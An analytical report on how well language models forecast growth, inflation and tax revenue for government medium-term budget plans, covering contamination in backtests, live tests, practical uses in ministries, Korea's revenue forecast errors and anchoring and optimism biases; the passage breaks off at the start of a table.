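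The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, US growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. Under the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave low forecasts. Under the fake date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation and forecast higher figures. In May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the real date than under the fake one because they treated the economy as recovering from the pandemic. Their explanations did not always reveal the date's effect on the forecasts. For 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a plausible economic argument for a recession without mentioning any event of the time, but it reached a different conclusion from the same figures under the fake date.

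The second test moves the limit to the forecast date, as an ordinary backtest does. The model can now use what it has learned about the years before May 2005, so a difference between the real and fake dates could have either of two causes. The model may be using information from after the forecast date, or it may be drawing on detailed knowledge of the period, such as news reports and policy decisions, that it will lack when it forecasts a year after its training ended. Eliseev and Seleznev call the second cause context bias. Either would make a backtest too favourable. The three models also failed this test. When told that the date was August 2008, Qwen3 Instruct explained its inflation forecast by citing the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

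Failing the tests is a serious warning of contamination but not proof, since a model might react to the dates themselves. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the limit in August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied only the supposed date, up to 2035. The forecasts changed a little, but usually much less than they did between real and fake dates. Passing the tests would not rule out contamination either, because later information could affect both sets of forecasts equally.

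These results may not apply to the survey studies, which used OpenAI models and gave them more information. But they show that the instruction to ignore the future, which Hansen and colleagues and many others have relied on, can fail without any visible sign.

### Live tests

A cleaner test uses only periods that the model's training data cannot cover. Hansen and colleagues did this for the four quarters of 2024, and the human median often beat the model's. The best simulated forecaster generally beat the best human, but a ministry could not have identified either in advance. Iadisernia and Camassa used the six rounds of the European survey from 2024 and early 2025. For current-year growth, GPT-4o missed by 0.17 points and the panel by 0.20. For current-year inflation, GPT-4o missed by 0.10 points and the panel by only 0.01.

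These samples are too small to rank the forecasters. The European results also do not meet the stricter rule that Eliseev and Seleznev recommend, of counting only periods after a model's release. The European study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, when most of that year had passed. It appeared in November 2025, before full-year growth and inflation for 2025 were known.

In a live test, researchers record each forecast before the actual figure exists. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, collected real-time forecasts of US inflation from ChatGPT and found them largely inaccurate and stale, although its forecasts had been comparable to existing benchmarks in backtests. Garavito-Acosta, Martinez-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Large Language Models for Inflation Forecasting in Colombia*,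 add detail in their review of earlier work. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, forecast the current month and the following 12. It was less accurate than the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimate for the current month, and its forecasts for later months hardly responded to new inflation data.

More recent models have done better on an easier task. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests nowcasts, which are estimates of a figure for a month or quarter that is over or nearly over, made before the official figure is published. Its live test, LiveMacroEval, covers 16 US indicators, including GDP, inflation, unemployment and house sales. Four language models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) produced a new estimate every hour until the official release. For March inflation, for example, they made estimates from the end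 of March until the release on 10 April. The first results cover releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

Zhao and colleagues mainly compared the models with the consensus forecast, which was the median from the economists Bloomberg surveys in the week before each release. To combine 16 very different indicators into one score, they weighted each by how strongly US share prices had reacted in the past when the figure surprised economists. They then converted the gap between a model's estimate and the consensus into an implied movement in share prices, and compared it with the actual movement around the release.

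The score is the consensus's squared error minus the model's, divided by the sum of the two. Zero means a tie with the consensus. Suppose share prices rise by 0.5% after a release. The consensus always implies no movement, so its squared error is 0.25. A model whose estimate implied a rise of 0.3% has a squared error of 0.04 and scores (0.25 − 0.04)/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.72. If the model had implied a fall of 0.3%, its score would be −0.44. The published scores use squared errors summed over all releases.

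GPT-5 scored +0.004, which is a tie with the consensus. The other three models scored modestly below the consensus, and the smallest did no better than an automatic statistical forecast. A forecaster who copied the consensus would score zero, but Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it.

Despite the overall tie, results differed widely between indicators. The models did better than the consensus on production and housing, where related data appear frequently before the release. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second measure of inflation accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly one-dollar bets on the releases at prediction-market prices. On GDP, three of the four models earned more than bets based on the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's estimate, but the New York Fed's estimate beat them all. On consumer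 prices, the Cleveland Fed's estimate and the consensus beat every model. These betting results are less reliable than they look, because GPT-5's 1,423 bets in one GDP window all depended on a single published figure.

The two live tests conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, language models forecast inflation less accurately than specialists did, and the Cleveland Fed's estimate beat the models. The tasks also differed in difficulty. A few weeks before a data release, a model that searches well can find much of the evidence, such as petrol prices for the month, but it can't look up next year's prices. The models in Zhao and colleagues' test were also about two years newer than GPT-4 Turbo, and newer ones exist now.

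Web search probably also explains part of the difference. GPT-5's estimate of March 2026 inflation stayed near 2.7% until 8 April, when it jumped to about 3%, close to the eventual figure. That day, the US government reported a fall in petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that mentioned inflation risks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump to these two events, which is plausible but hard to verify from one case. But search may not be enough on its own. Eliseev and Seleznev cite AI Inflation Expectations, the website where Alam and colleagues publish ChatGPT's forecasts, as a set-up with internet search.

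Search also makes reliable backtests harder to run. When Zhao and colleagues let the models continue estimating for five days after a release, the estimates moved straight to the published figure. A backtest with unrestricted search would therefore measure how well a model finds old statistics.

Accuracy also depends on how developers set up the models. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared three set-ups of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a plain request, it scored −0.080. Adding a financial-analysis tool raised the score to −0.055, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A team of three agents, one coordinating, one researching and one checking independently, scored +0.020. Part of the team's advantage came from staying much closer to the consensus than the plain version did, much like the gain from shrinking growth forecasts towards an average. The team also got the direction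 of the surprise right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the plain version.

### Forecasts two years ahead in Colombia

Garavito-Acosta and colleagues at Colombia's central bank are running a live test with a longer horizon. Since early 2026, GPT and Gemini models have produced new forecasts of Colombian inflation every day, covering each of the next 24 months. There is not yet enough actual inflation data to judge their accuracy, so the results so far only show how the forecasts behave.

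They ran six experiments in which the models received progressively more information:

- In the first, a model searched the web for the latest inflation figures.
- In the second, it received the full history of inflation instead.
- The third added the exchange rate, the central bank's interest rate and GDP growth, and required forecasts of all four together.
- The fourth added dozens of other indicators, such as unemployment, producer prices and oil prices.
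- The fifth added standard economic relationships, a list of current pressures on prices that experts had written, and automatic checks for consistency.
- The sixth replaced the experts' list with a web search for current news, and the model had to estimate how much each shock would affect inflation.

Colombia's inflation was about 6% in mid-2026, and the central bank's target is 3%. In the first four experiments, the forecasts moved quickly towards 3%, whatever was happening in the economy. In the last two, forecast inflation stayed high for a time before falling, which was closer to what Colombian analysts expected. In the sixth experiment, Gemini forecast a rise to about 7.1% by the end of 2026 and a fall to 4.6% by December 2027.

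The change does not by itself show that the richer forecasts are better. The instructions for the sixth experiment treated a forecast as inconsistent if it did not visibly reflect the shocks the model had identified, so the new shape partly results from the instructions. But the early experiments show that a model with little context can fall back on an official target. A growth forecast could similarly drift back to the long-run rate the model associates with the country.

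GPT's and Gemini's inflation forecasts differed more for later dates. Both put inflation at about 7.1% in December 2026, but for December 2027 GPT forecast 5.3% and Gemini 4.6%. From January to June, GPT raised its December 2027 forecast by 0.9 percentage points and Gemini by 0.4, although the forecasts dated before mid-April came from backtests.

Other studies that Garavito-Acosta and colleagues review suggest that sudden changes will be the hardest part of this test. In a backtest for Argentina, GPT-4o mini was about as accurate as the central bank's survey while inflation was moderate, but it greatly underestimated the sharpest rises. In a study of India, every method, including language models and traditional statistical models, missed a sharp fall in inflation in July 2025.

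### Three to five years ahead

Only one of these studies scored forecasts for the later years of a plan. In Iadisernia and Camassa's backtest, GPT-4o's forecasts four to five years ahead were off by an average of 0.85 points for growth, the same as the human panel's, and 0.75 points for inflation, compared with the panel's 0.74.

The model and the panel tied in about three-quarters of the individual comparisons for growth and in more than four-fifths for inflation. They tied so often because the model's instructions included the panel's previous median for the same distant year. For January 2013, for example, GPT-4o received the panel's earlier forecast of 1.7% growth in 2017 before making its own. Professional forecasters seldom change such a figure much from one quarter to the next, so a model that repeats it will usually tie with them. The result shows that GPT-4o can reproduce a consensus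 forecast at this horizon, but not that it can improve on one. The ties also suggest that GPT-4o made little use of hindsight, since a model that drew on its memory of 2017 should have beaten the panel.

The backtest did not compare GPT-4o's forecasts with a country's average past growth, which often predicts growth three to five years ahead as accurately as the IMF does. None of the studies recorded a live forecast of growth, revenue or borrowing that far ahead.

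Evidence from live forecasts will be slow to arrive. A model's 2025 forecast of growth in 2030 cannot be scored until statisticians publish the 2030 figures in early 2031. By then, ministries will be using newer models, so live forecasts made as far ahead as a medium-term plan will always measure the accuracy of models several generations old.

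## Which jobs a language model can do in preparing a plan

Besides forecasting distant years, staff preparing a medium-term plan read large numbers of documents, compare other people's forecasts, check assumptions and write scenarios. They can check a language model's work on several of these jobs within days. They would have to wait until 2031 to learn how well it forecast 2030, which is too late for a finance ministry deciding now whether to use one. The table lists five jobs in the order a planning team does them.

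| Job | What the team supplies | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Turning text into indicators | News, company reports, central bank statements | A score for each document, which the team averages by month or quarter |
| Producing a challenger forecast | Economic data as known on one date, and the policy assumption | A median and a range for each year of the plan |
| Combining existing forecasts | Outside forecasts and each forecaster's past errors | One forecast for each variable |
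| Checking assumptions | The draft plan, earlier plans and outturns | A list of assumptions that past outcomes do not support, with quotations |
| Drafting conditional scenarios | The plan and a stated shock or policy change | A sequence of events, and the variables to change in the ministry's economic model |

### Turning news and reports into indicators

Official statistics appear weeks or months after the period they describe, while news and company announcements appear at once. Economists used to turn text into numbers by counting words from a fixed list. That method classifies "fears of a recession have faded" as bad news because of the words "fears" and "recession". A language model can read the whole sentence and classify it correctly.

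Two economists at the IMF review the evidence on using language models to read and classify documents in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026). In one study they cite, GPT models judged whether Federal Reserve announcements leaned towards higher or lower interest rates, and agreed with human experts more often than earlier methods did. Other researchers have used language models to classify sentences from more than 75,000 central bank documents and to build a record of countries' restrictions on cross-border money flows since the 1950s, which is more reading than a ministry could pay its staff to do.

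Most of these studies measure whether the model agrees with human readers, not whether it improves a forecast. Some also show that scores from news or company calls help predict share prices. For a medium-term plan, the likely benefit is a better estimate of where the economy stands now. An error in that estimate affects every year of the plan. If the tax base is 1% smaller than the ministry thinks and growth is as forecast, revenue will be about 1% short in each later year too.

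Models typically fail by reading too literally. Ganum and Atashbar asked models whether IMF reports covered financial policies outside a set list. The models often answered yes because a report mentioned payment systems or cryptocurrency rules, while economists answered no because the report did not discuss them in depth. Similarly, a ministry's index of business investment could count projects that a company had only mentioned. Staff can catch such cases by asking the model to quote the passage behind each score.

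Changing the model can also change the index even if the economy hasn't changed. On the same 2024 reports, GPT-4o's ratings matched economists' ratings 59% of the time and those of OpenAI's o1 matched 75% of the time, although o1 also had better instructions. A team that switches models therefore has to score the old documents again.

### Producing a challenger forecast

A challenger forecast is a second forecast, made independently of the official one and set beside it to test it. A team can produce one in seven steps:

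1. Fix the data. Choose a date, normally the one on which the official forecasters stopped taking in new data, and collect the figures as they stood then, without later revisions.
2. State the policy condition and the definitions that the official projection uses, such as current policy, real GDP and financial years.
3. Withhold the official figure. This includes switching off web search or limiting it to a saved set of documents, because a forecasting agent will otherwise find the official projection, or an earlier version of it, in the news.
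4. Ask for a median and a range for each year, such as the growth rates that the model thinks have a 10% chance of being too high and a 10% chance of being too low.
5. Repeat the request with models from several developers and with several wordings.
6. Take the median of the answers for each year, and do the same for each end of the range.
7. Store the data, the instructions, the model versions, the dates and every answer, including any that look odd, before anyone compares them with the official projection.

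As an invented example, suppose the official projection for third-year growth is 2.5%, and three models each answer three wordings of the request.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Model B | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Model C | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The median of the nine answers is 1.8%, or 0.7 points below the official figure. If the gap were the same in all five years and the challenger forecast proved right, a government that collects 40% of GDP in revenue would collect about 1.4% of GDP less than planned in the final year. The ministry would then have to explain what it knows that justifies the difference.

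The nine answers lie between 1.4% and 2.1%. This spread reflects only how much the models and wordings differ, not the range in which growth is likely to fall. GPT-4o's repeated answers to the European Central Bank's survey varied about a fifth as much as the human forecasters' did, so a team that used the spread of answers to measure risk would greatly underestimate it. The ranges from step 4 are meant for measuring risk, though they also need testing.

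Running a model more than once matters because a single run can mislead. Ganum and Atashbar twice asked GPT-4.1 the same questions about a sample of 35 economies. Its yes-or-no answers matched 93% of the time, but its ratings fell on the same side of the line between strong and weak only 83% of the time. Forecasts call for judgement, as ratings do, so they probably vary at least as much.

Withholding the official figure can make a model's forecast less accurate. Hansen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini forecast real GDP much less accurately without earlier human forecasts and other background. But a model that sees a respected forecast tends to repeat it, as GPT-4.5 did with market prices, and a forecast that repeats the official projection can't be used to test it. A team could run the procedure twice, once with no forecasts and once with outside forecasts but not its own ministry's.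 If both results fall below the official projection, they are stronger evidence that it is too high than either result alone.

Even then, the challenger is only partly independent, because the model was trained on text that includes the ministry's past projections and press coverage of them. An outside body judging a published plan should also use models whose training ended before the plan was published.

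The models typically fail by returning smoothly to a familiar number. In Colombia, for example, models with little information fell back on the inflation target. Several models may do this together, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. The case for the procedure rests on evidence about its parts, such as averaging and copying, not on a record of challengers that were right where ministries were wrong.

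### Combining existing forecasts

By this stage a planning team usually has forecasts from banks, research institutes and international organisations, and has to combine them into one figure. Giving more weight to forecasters with better records often fails to improve on a plain average, because a few years of results are weak evidence of who is really better, and because forecasters join and leave the panel.

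Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, tested whether a language model could weight experts' forecasts. They used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which began in 1999. For each round, they gave Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the individual experts' forecasts and the actual figures for the previous three quarters. They instructed it to favour experts with better records, correct for experts who react late, and take account of recent trends. Qwen returned a single number. The table, calculated from Ren and Wang's estimates, compares the typical size of Qwen's percentage errors with that of a plain average.

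| Variable | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All three variables | 11% smaller | 6% smaller (could be chance) |
| GDP growth | 23% smaller | 11% larger (could be chance) |
| Inflation | 3% smaller (could be chance) | No clear difference |
| Unemployment | 6% smaller | No clear difference |

Qwen's advantage had disappeared by the second year. Ren and Wang think this is because the experts' forecasts are poor that far ahead and so give the model little useful information.

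The one-year result also depends on the error measure, the instructions and the model. Percentage errors become very large when growth is close to zero. If growth is 0.2% and the forecast was 1%, a miss of 0.8 points counts as a 400% error. When Ren and Wang measured errors in points instead, the gain on growth fell to about 12% and was only weakly significant. Removing any one of the three instructions cut the overall gain to 3–4%, which could be due to chance. With DeepSeek in place of Qwen, the gain one year ahead was about 8%, again weakly significant, and errors two years ahead were larger than those of the plain average.

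Some of the remaining gain could come from contamination, because Ren and Wang told Qwen the date it was forecasting and its training text covered most of the period. They also told it to use recent trends, which allowed it to depart from the experts' forecasts altogether. The gain may therefore have come from its own forecast or its memory, and not from weighting the experts better.

A team that wants to try this can ask the model for the weights and do the multiplication in a spreadsheet, so that an auditor can reproduce the result and see whether one forecaster dominates it. Asking the model to explain its number is a weaker safeguard, because the explanation can leave out what changed the answer, as DeepSeek's did in the fake date tests. Until someone shows a gain in a live test, the plain average is the better default.

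### Checking the plan's assumptions against past outcomes

A plan contains dozens of assumptions, such as the profit margins behind corporation tax or the share of investment budgets that departments will leave unspent. Few readers have time to compare each with what happened before. A language model can find the assumptions in the draft and in earlier plans, and match them with the actual figures. An ordinary program should then calculate the differences, because this is simple arithmetic and a program gives the same answer every time.

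The closest test of this job is Ganum and Atashbar's main experiment. They used 543 of the IMF's regular reports on member countries from 2016 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. Economists had already rated, from 1 to 4, how well each report's main analysis, risk assessment and policy advice covered the links between the financial system and the wider economy. For reports from 2022 onwards, they had also answered 40 yes-or-no questions. GPT models then read each report and filled in the same questionnaire.

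Ganum and Atashbar counted a model's rating as accurate if it fell on the same side of 3 as the economist's. By this measure, the more advanced models (o1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) were accurate on 71–75% of the 2024 reports. For the two previous years, the range was 44–74%. These models' answers to the yes-or-no questions matched the economists' 76–81% of the time in 2024.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The published error rates imply that economists rated roughly 55% of the 2024 reports at 3 or above, so a program that called every report good would have been right about as often. A match rate of 76–81% means the model and the economist disagree on eight to ten of the 40 questions per report. The models also tended to be more generous than the economists, which is a serious fault in a checker.

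Models matched economists on about 80% of factual questions and 71% of open-ended ones, but when asked for a rating, they gave exactly the same one only about 7% of the time. A ministry should therefore ask for facts that staff can verify, such as "What growth rate does the plan assume for 2029, and on which page?", and avoid asking whether the assumption is reasonable. The models' self-reported confidence averaged 81–88% and was slightly lower on open-ended questions. Staff could use it to decide which answers to read first, but not which to skip.

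The experiment measured how well models judge what a report covers. The models did not have to compare assumptions with outcomes, so the results support using them only to read reports. All the models came from OpenAI, which has since released much stronger ones.

### Drafting conditional scenarios

Once the central forecast is settled, the team has to show what would happen if it is wrong. They can give a language model the plan and a condition, for example that energy prices double in 2028 and stay high for two years while tax and spending policy does not change. A useful answer lists the consequences in order: import costs rise at once, inflation follows, household spending weakens, and benefits linked to prices cost more a year later. Staff enter these changes in the ministry's economic model, which calculates the deficit and the debt.

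This division of labour follows from language models' poor numerical answers to conditional questions. Those answers do not show whether models can identify relevant shocks and consequences, and an experienced economist can judge a draft of these in minutes.

The typical failure is a scenario whose parts do not fit together, such as one where exports collapse while corporation tax keeps growing. Consistency checks like those in the Colombian experiments reduce this risk. Another failure is to treat what usually accompanies a policy as its effect, as BISTRO did with interest rates. A ministry's own model can be wrong too, but staff can find and change the equation responsible.

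### What governments use now

Most AI in finance ministries is older machine learning, which finds patterns in tables of numbers and cannot answer a written request. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes AI in public finance as a continuation of earlier technology, with ministries using it mainly to automate small tasks and make predictions. Ministries have been cautious about letting language models write fiscal reports, partly because it is unclear who would be responsible for a mistake.

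Sweden's National Financial Management Authority built a machine-learning application that forecast GDP more accurately than the country's official forecasts from before the pandemic. It also shows how much each variable contributed to the forecast over time. The OECD considers this breakdown important because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain, and a ministry has to defend its figures in public. The comparison stops before the pandemic, so it does not show how accurate the application would be during a large shock.

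Brazil's treasury used neural networks, a form of machine learning, to sort local government spending into international categories. The work took eight hours instead of 1,000 and was over 97% accurate. In France, the tax authority tested a system on 2,500 municipalities to find those heading for financial trouble. It flagged about 40% of them, and the previous system had missed roughly one in six of those.

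At a forum in Seoul in September 2025, an Estonian budget official said the finance ministry had used AI to analyse hundreds of pages of policy documents and propose savings, according to Asia Economy's *The 13th Korea-OECD International Fiscal Forum Held*. A French official said AI had predicted company profits for the following year's revenue forecast, with staff checking the data. Estonia's example looks more like a job for a language model.

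Ведомости reported in *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026) that Russia's finance ministry plans to go further and use AI models in its forecasts of federal revenue, according to the ministry's budget, tax and customs policy document for 2027–2029. "AI models" could mean language models or other kinds of machine learning. If it means language models, Sweden's results are no evidence of how well they would do.

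### Korea's revenue forecasts

South Korea has the most to gain from better revenue forecasts and has discussed its AI work more openly than most. In 2021 it collected about 61 trillion won more tax than its original budget forecast, the largest error on record at the time. According to Kim's *Historic High Error Rate 'Dishonor'... Government to Change Tax Revenue Estimation Method*, the ministry promised a new forecasting model, more outside forecasts, extra estimates during the year and an early-warning system. Revenue later fell far short of forecasts.

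In the table, a positive error is a revenue shortfall. The 2026 figure compares the supplementary budget the government prepared in March with its new estimate in September.

| Year | Error in total tax revenue (trillion won) | Error as a share of the forecast | Error in corporation tax (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +56.4 | +14% | +24.6 |
| 2024 | +30.8 | +8% | +15.2 |
| 2025 | +8.5 | +2% | +3.9 |
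| 2026 | −63.2 | −15% | −35.0 |

The 2023 shortfall was worth about $41 billion at the exchange rate of September 2026. The government cut its 2025 forecast by 10.3 trillion won during the year, and revenue then came in 1.8 trillion above the lower forecast, so the 2025 figure depends on which forecast is judged. Asia Economy's *National Tax Revenue at 373.9 Trillion Won* (2026) shows that value added tax was the largest cause of the 2025 shortfall, at 8.8 trillion won, while taxes on wages and inheritances beat the budget.

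In October 2026 the national audit office published its findings on the errors of 2021–24, which averaged 51.5 trillion won a year. 서 and 김 (2026), in *“예측 시스템 자체 오류”…세수오차, 4년간 평균 51.5조*, report that the auditors attributed 81% of the error to the revenue model and 19% to unforeseen changes in the business cycle. The 81% also includes mistakes in the forecasts fed into the model and in the estimated effects of tax changes, so better equations would not necessarily have removed that much of the error.

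A check against past outcomes might have found some of the faults. For the 2023 corporation tax forecast, officials used the past average profit margin, although the war in Ukraine had already made lower profits likely. For capital gains tax, the model's assumptions about how property prices and sales affect revenue did not match the actual data. When the auditors corrected those assumptions, the error fell from 7 trillion won to 3.1 trillion for 2023 and from 4 trillion to 1.6 trillion for 2024. The auditors had the advantage of hindsight, but they did not need AI to make the correction.

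The errors affected more than the published deficit. To cover the shortfalls of 2023 and 2024, the government moved about 32 trillion won from special funds, using a gap in the rules that let it avoid a vote in parliament. It also cut grants to local governments by 10.4 trillion won without consulting them.

The finance ministry began working on AI forecasts with the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, in 2024. After that year's shortfall, the ministry said it was exploring AI models and might bring in outside experts, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's tax revenue falls $5.2 bil. won in 2024* (2025). The institute concentrates on corporation tax, which depends most on company results and the business cycle. Its project director, Yeonhee Lee, told the Seoul forum that revenue forecasts have such long cycles that their accuracy is difficult to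 discuss.

The ministry now uses an AI model to estimate companies' operating profits before their accounts are available. This is more like turning early information into an indicator than forecasting the economy, and the ministry has not said whether it involves a language model. On 6 October 2026 the finance minister told parliament that the ministry had used the model for the March supplementary budget but that it had not foreseen the boom in semiconductors. 임 (2026), in *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'*, notes that the minister gave no figures for the model's errors and no results from later checks.

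The model's effect on forecast errors has therefore not been measured. Errors shrank between 2023 and 2025, but corporate profits were recovering, and the government prepared the 2025 budget in the same year that the AI research began. The error grew again in 2026, when the model was in use, but that is one forecast in an exceptional year, and the ministry's older methods might have produced a larger error.

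Evidence for forecasting Korean taxes with older machine learning methods is a little better. Mun and Lee, in *A Study on Local Tax Revenue Forecasting using Machine Learning Methodology*, tested several methods against the existing one on total local tax revenue from 2017 to 2023, and found that neural networks forecast accurately. But seven annual totals are a small sample, and local taxes exclude the national corporation tax, which caused the largest errors.

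The chip boom has also made the revenue projection in Korea's medium-term plan out of date. In August 2026 the government expected 2027 tax revenue to exceed that projection by more than 100 trillion won, according to 이데일리's *박홍근 "내년 세수, 중장기 전기계획대비 100조 더 걷힌다"* (2026). The proposed 2027 budget assumes 584.4 trillion won in tax and raises spending by 12.8%, according to Jun's *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle* (2026). Corporation tax makes up 37% of that revenue, compared with 19% of tax collected in 2024.

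Much now depends on one industry. If corporation tax in 2027 only matched the latest estimate for 2026, revenue would fall about 80 trillion won, or 14%, short of the budget, the same proportion as in 2023. The government plans to save part of the windfall in a new fund, with 104 trillion won held in reserve next year, enough to cover such a gap. But it calculates the fund's main income from expected revenue above the long-run trend, not from tax already collected, so the same forecast error would also shrink the reserve.

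## When AI assistance corrects the bias and when it adds to it

A language model can expose an optimistic growth assumption or reinforce it. The result depends on how accurate the model is, what staff show it, how they word the request and which of its answers they keep.

### What an outside forecast can correct

A model's forecast costs so little that even a small finance ministry or parliamentary budget office can have a second forecast for every plan. The company that built the model has no stake in the country's deficit. If staff withhold the official figure, the forecast does not start from the number ministers want. A model may also move its growth forecast back towards the historical average, which Ho and Mauro found professional forecasters neglect to do. If its forecast is close to that average and well below the official projection, a parliament or a lender can ask why the next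 five years should be so much better than the past.

Pulling a forecast back towards the historical average helps most when a ministry has assumed that a boom will continue, but it can do harm when that average is out of date. In Britain after 2008, a model that pulled forecasts of productivity growth back towards the earlier rate of about 2% would have repeated the OBR's mistake. No model can predict when the next energy shock will come or whether ministers will carry out the cuts they have announced. A government that wants to show a deficit below 3% of GDP can ignore a challenger forecast, as euro-area governments ignored private forecasts.

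Language models sometimes extrapolate from recent data instead of pulling forecasts towards the average. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave the most weight to the latest returns when forecasting share returns from past ones. Anthropic's Claude did much the same. A ministry that wants a forecast to allow for reversion to the mean should therefore include the long-run average in the request, or use a spreadsheet to move the forecast towards that average.

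### Copying the official figure

A model that is given the official figure may drift towards it. Psychologists call a number's influence on later estimates anchoring, and it affects language models too. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that a number in the request biased models' estimates towards it, though least in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), higher numbers generally raised the estimates of six small, older models, but by very different amounts, and sometimes lowered those of one model.

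A model's confidence also affects how it responds to an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while unsure models gave way even when they were right. Any forecaster should be unsure about growth four years ahead.

The evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that models copied the consensus on US indicators, but those models were estimating figures due within weeks or months and could search for fresh data. Models have copied more when they had less information, as GPT-4.5 did with market prices and GPT-4o did with the European panel's forecasts for distant years.

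A short formula shows how much copying costs. Suppose the official growth projection is too high by b points a year, and the model's own forecast would be right on average. After reading the official figure, the model moves a fraction a of the way towards it, so its forecast is now ab too high. If the plan gives the official figure a weight of w and the model's forecast a weight of 1 − w, the remaining bias is

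wb + (1 − w)ab = b[w + (1 − w)a].

The table uses b = 0.8 points and w = 0.5. The last column assumes that the government collects 40% of GDP in revenue.

| Fraction of the way the model moves (a) | Gap between official figure and model (points) | Bias left in the plan (points a year) | Revenue overestimated in year five (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
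| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

Copying alone can't make the plan more optimistic than the official projection. The harm comes from how a ministry reads the second column. If it sees a gap of 0.08 points, it will think that an independent forecast has confirmed its own, and it may then keep a smaller safety margin than it would have without the model.

Staff can measure a directly by giving the model the same request twice, once with an invented official projection of 1.5% and once with 3.5%. If the median forecast rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, that is one point for a two-point change in the projection, so a is 0.5. A model with a high value of a is usable only if it has no access to the official figure.

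### Whether models are optimistic themselves

A model that has never seen the official projection may still be too optimistic. The most direct evidence comes from an IMF experiment in which models and economists rated the Fund's country reports from 1 to 4. Ganum and Atashbar found that GPT-4o gave high ratings much more often than the economists did. Newer models and better instructions, including examples of strong and weak reports, reduced this bias but did not remove it. OpenAI's o1 gave the highest ratings less often than the economists did, but it rarely gave low ones. Economists had given a rating below 3 to 29% of the 2024 reports that o1 rated 3 or higher.

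The models' ratings also differed less between countries than the economists' did. On average, economists rated reports on low-income countries 0.77 points below those on advanced economies, while GPT-5 rated them 0.41 points below.

Ganum and Atashbar suggest several causes but cannot determine which ones apply. The text that models learn from may be mostly neutral or positive, and training a model to be helpful may discourage criticism. A model may also give a report credit just for having a section on risk. Economists may grade reports against one another, while the model reads each one alone. The first two causes could also affect a growth forecast, but the last two concern only marking.

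Some evidence on probabilities seems to point to general optimism. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 invented situations, such as a person taking an exam, and asked separately for the chances of success and failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for 14 models the total was 4 to 17 points too high. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 5 and 8 points too low. Cho and Koshiyama call the first group optimistic and the second pessimistic.

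Their score does not really measure optimism, because it treats overstating the chance of failure the same as overstating the chance of success. A model that overstated only the chance of failure would count as optimistic, and one that gave success 80% and failure 20%, when each was equally likely, would score zero. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the highest scorers, gave success an average of 57% and failure an average of 56%, which looks more like a tendency to overstate the chance of whatever event the question names. Forecasts of real events fit that reading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions with known answers, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

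In a finance ministry, this tendency would lead to optimism because officials will ask how likely the plan is to meet its deficit target, and the answer will be too high. Staff can check by also asking how likely the plan is to miss it. If the answers are 65% and 50%, they total 115%, and dividing 65% by that total lowers the estimated chance of success to 57%.

Stating the historical frequency works better still. When Cho and Koshiyama included it in the description, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared. A warning about optimism helped less. It lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by less than four percentage points, when the model's two answers added up to 110%.

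The closest evidence on numerical forecasts comes from the study of share returns. GPT-4 received past monthly returns that averaged 1.4%, and its forecasts were significantly higher than both that average and the 1.15% average of the returns that followed. This result may not apply to GDP forecasts or to newer models, and it is still unknown whether today's models overestimate growth three to five years ahead.

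If a model's own forecast is too high by c points, the remaining bias becomes wb + (1 − w)[ab + (1 − a)c]. With c at 0.3 and the other values as before, the bias rises from 0.6 to about 0.68 points. The model makes the plan more optimistic than the official projection only if c is larger than b. That is unlikely to happen by itself, but the way staff use the model can cause it.

### Steering a forecast through its wording

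Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, showed how much a description of the forecaster can change a forecast. He gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o the US data available at four dates in 2021 and asked them to forecast monthly inflation for the rest of the year. One version of the request described the forecaster as an economist who had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the oil embargo and the high inflation that followed. Another described an economist who had started in the mid-2000s and had known mostly low inflation. The data and the other instructions were identical, and each model answered each request five times.

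The table shows the average forecast for 2021 inflation at three of the dates. The outturn was 6.93%.

| Data available in | "Experienced" | "Young" | Gap (points) | Months still to forecast | Gap over those months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
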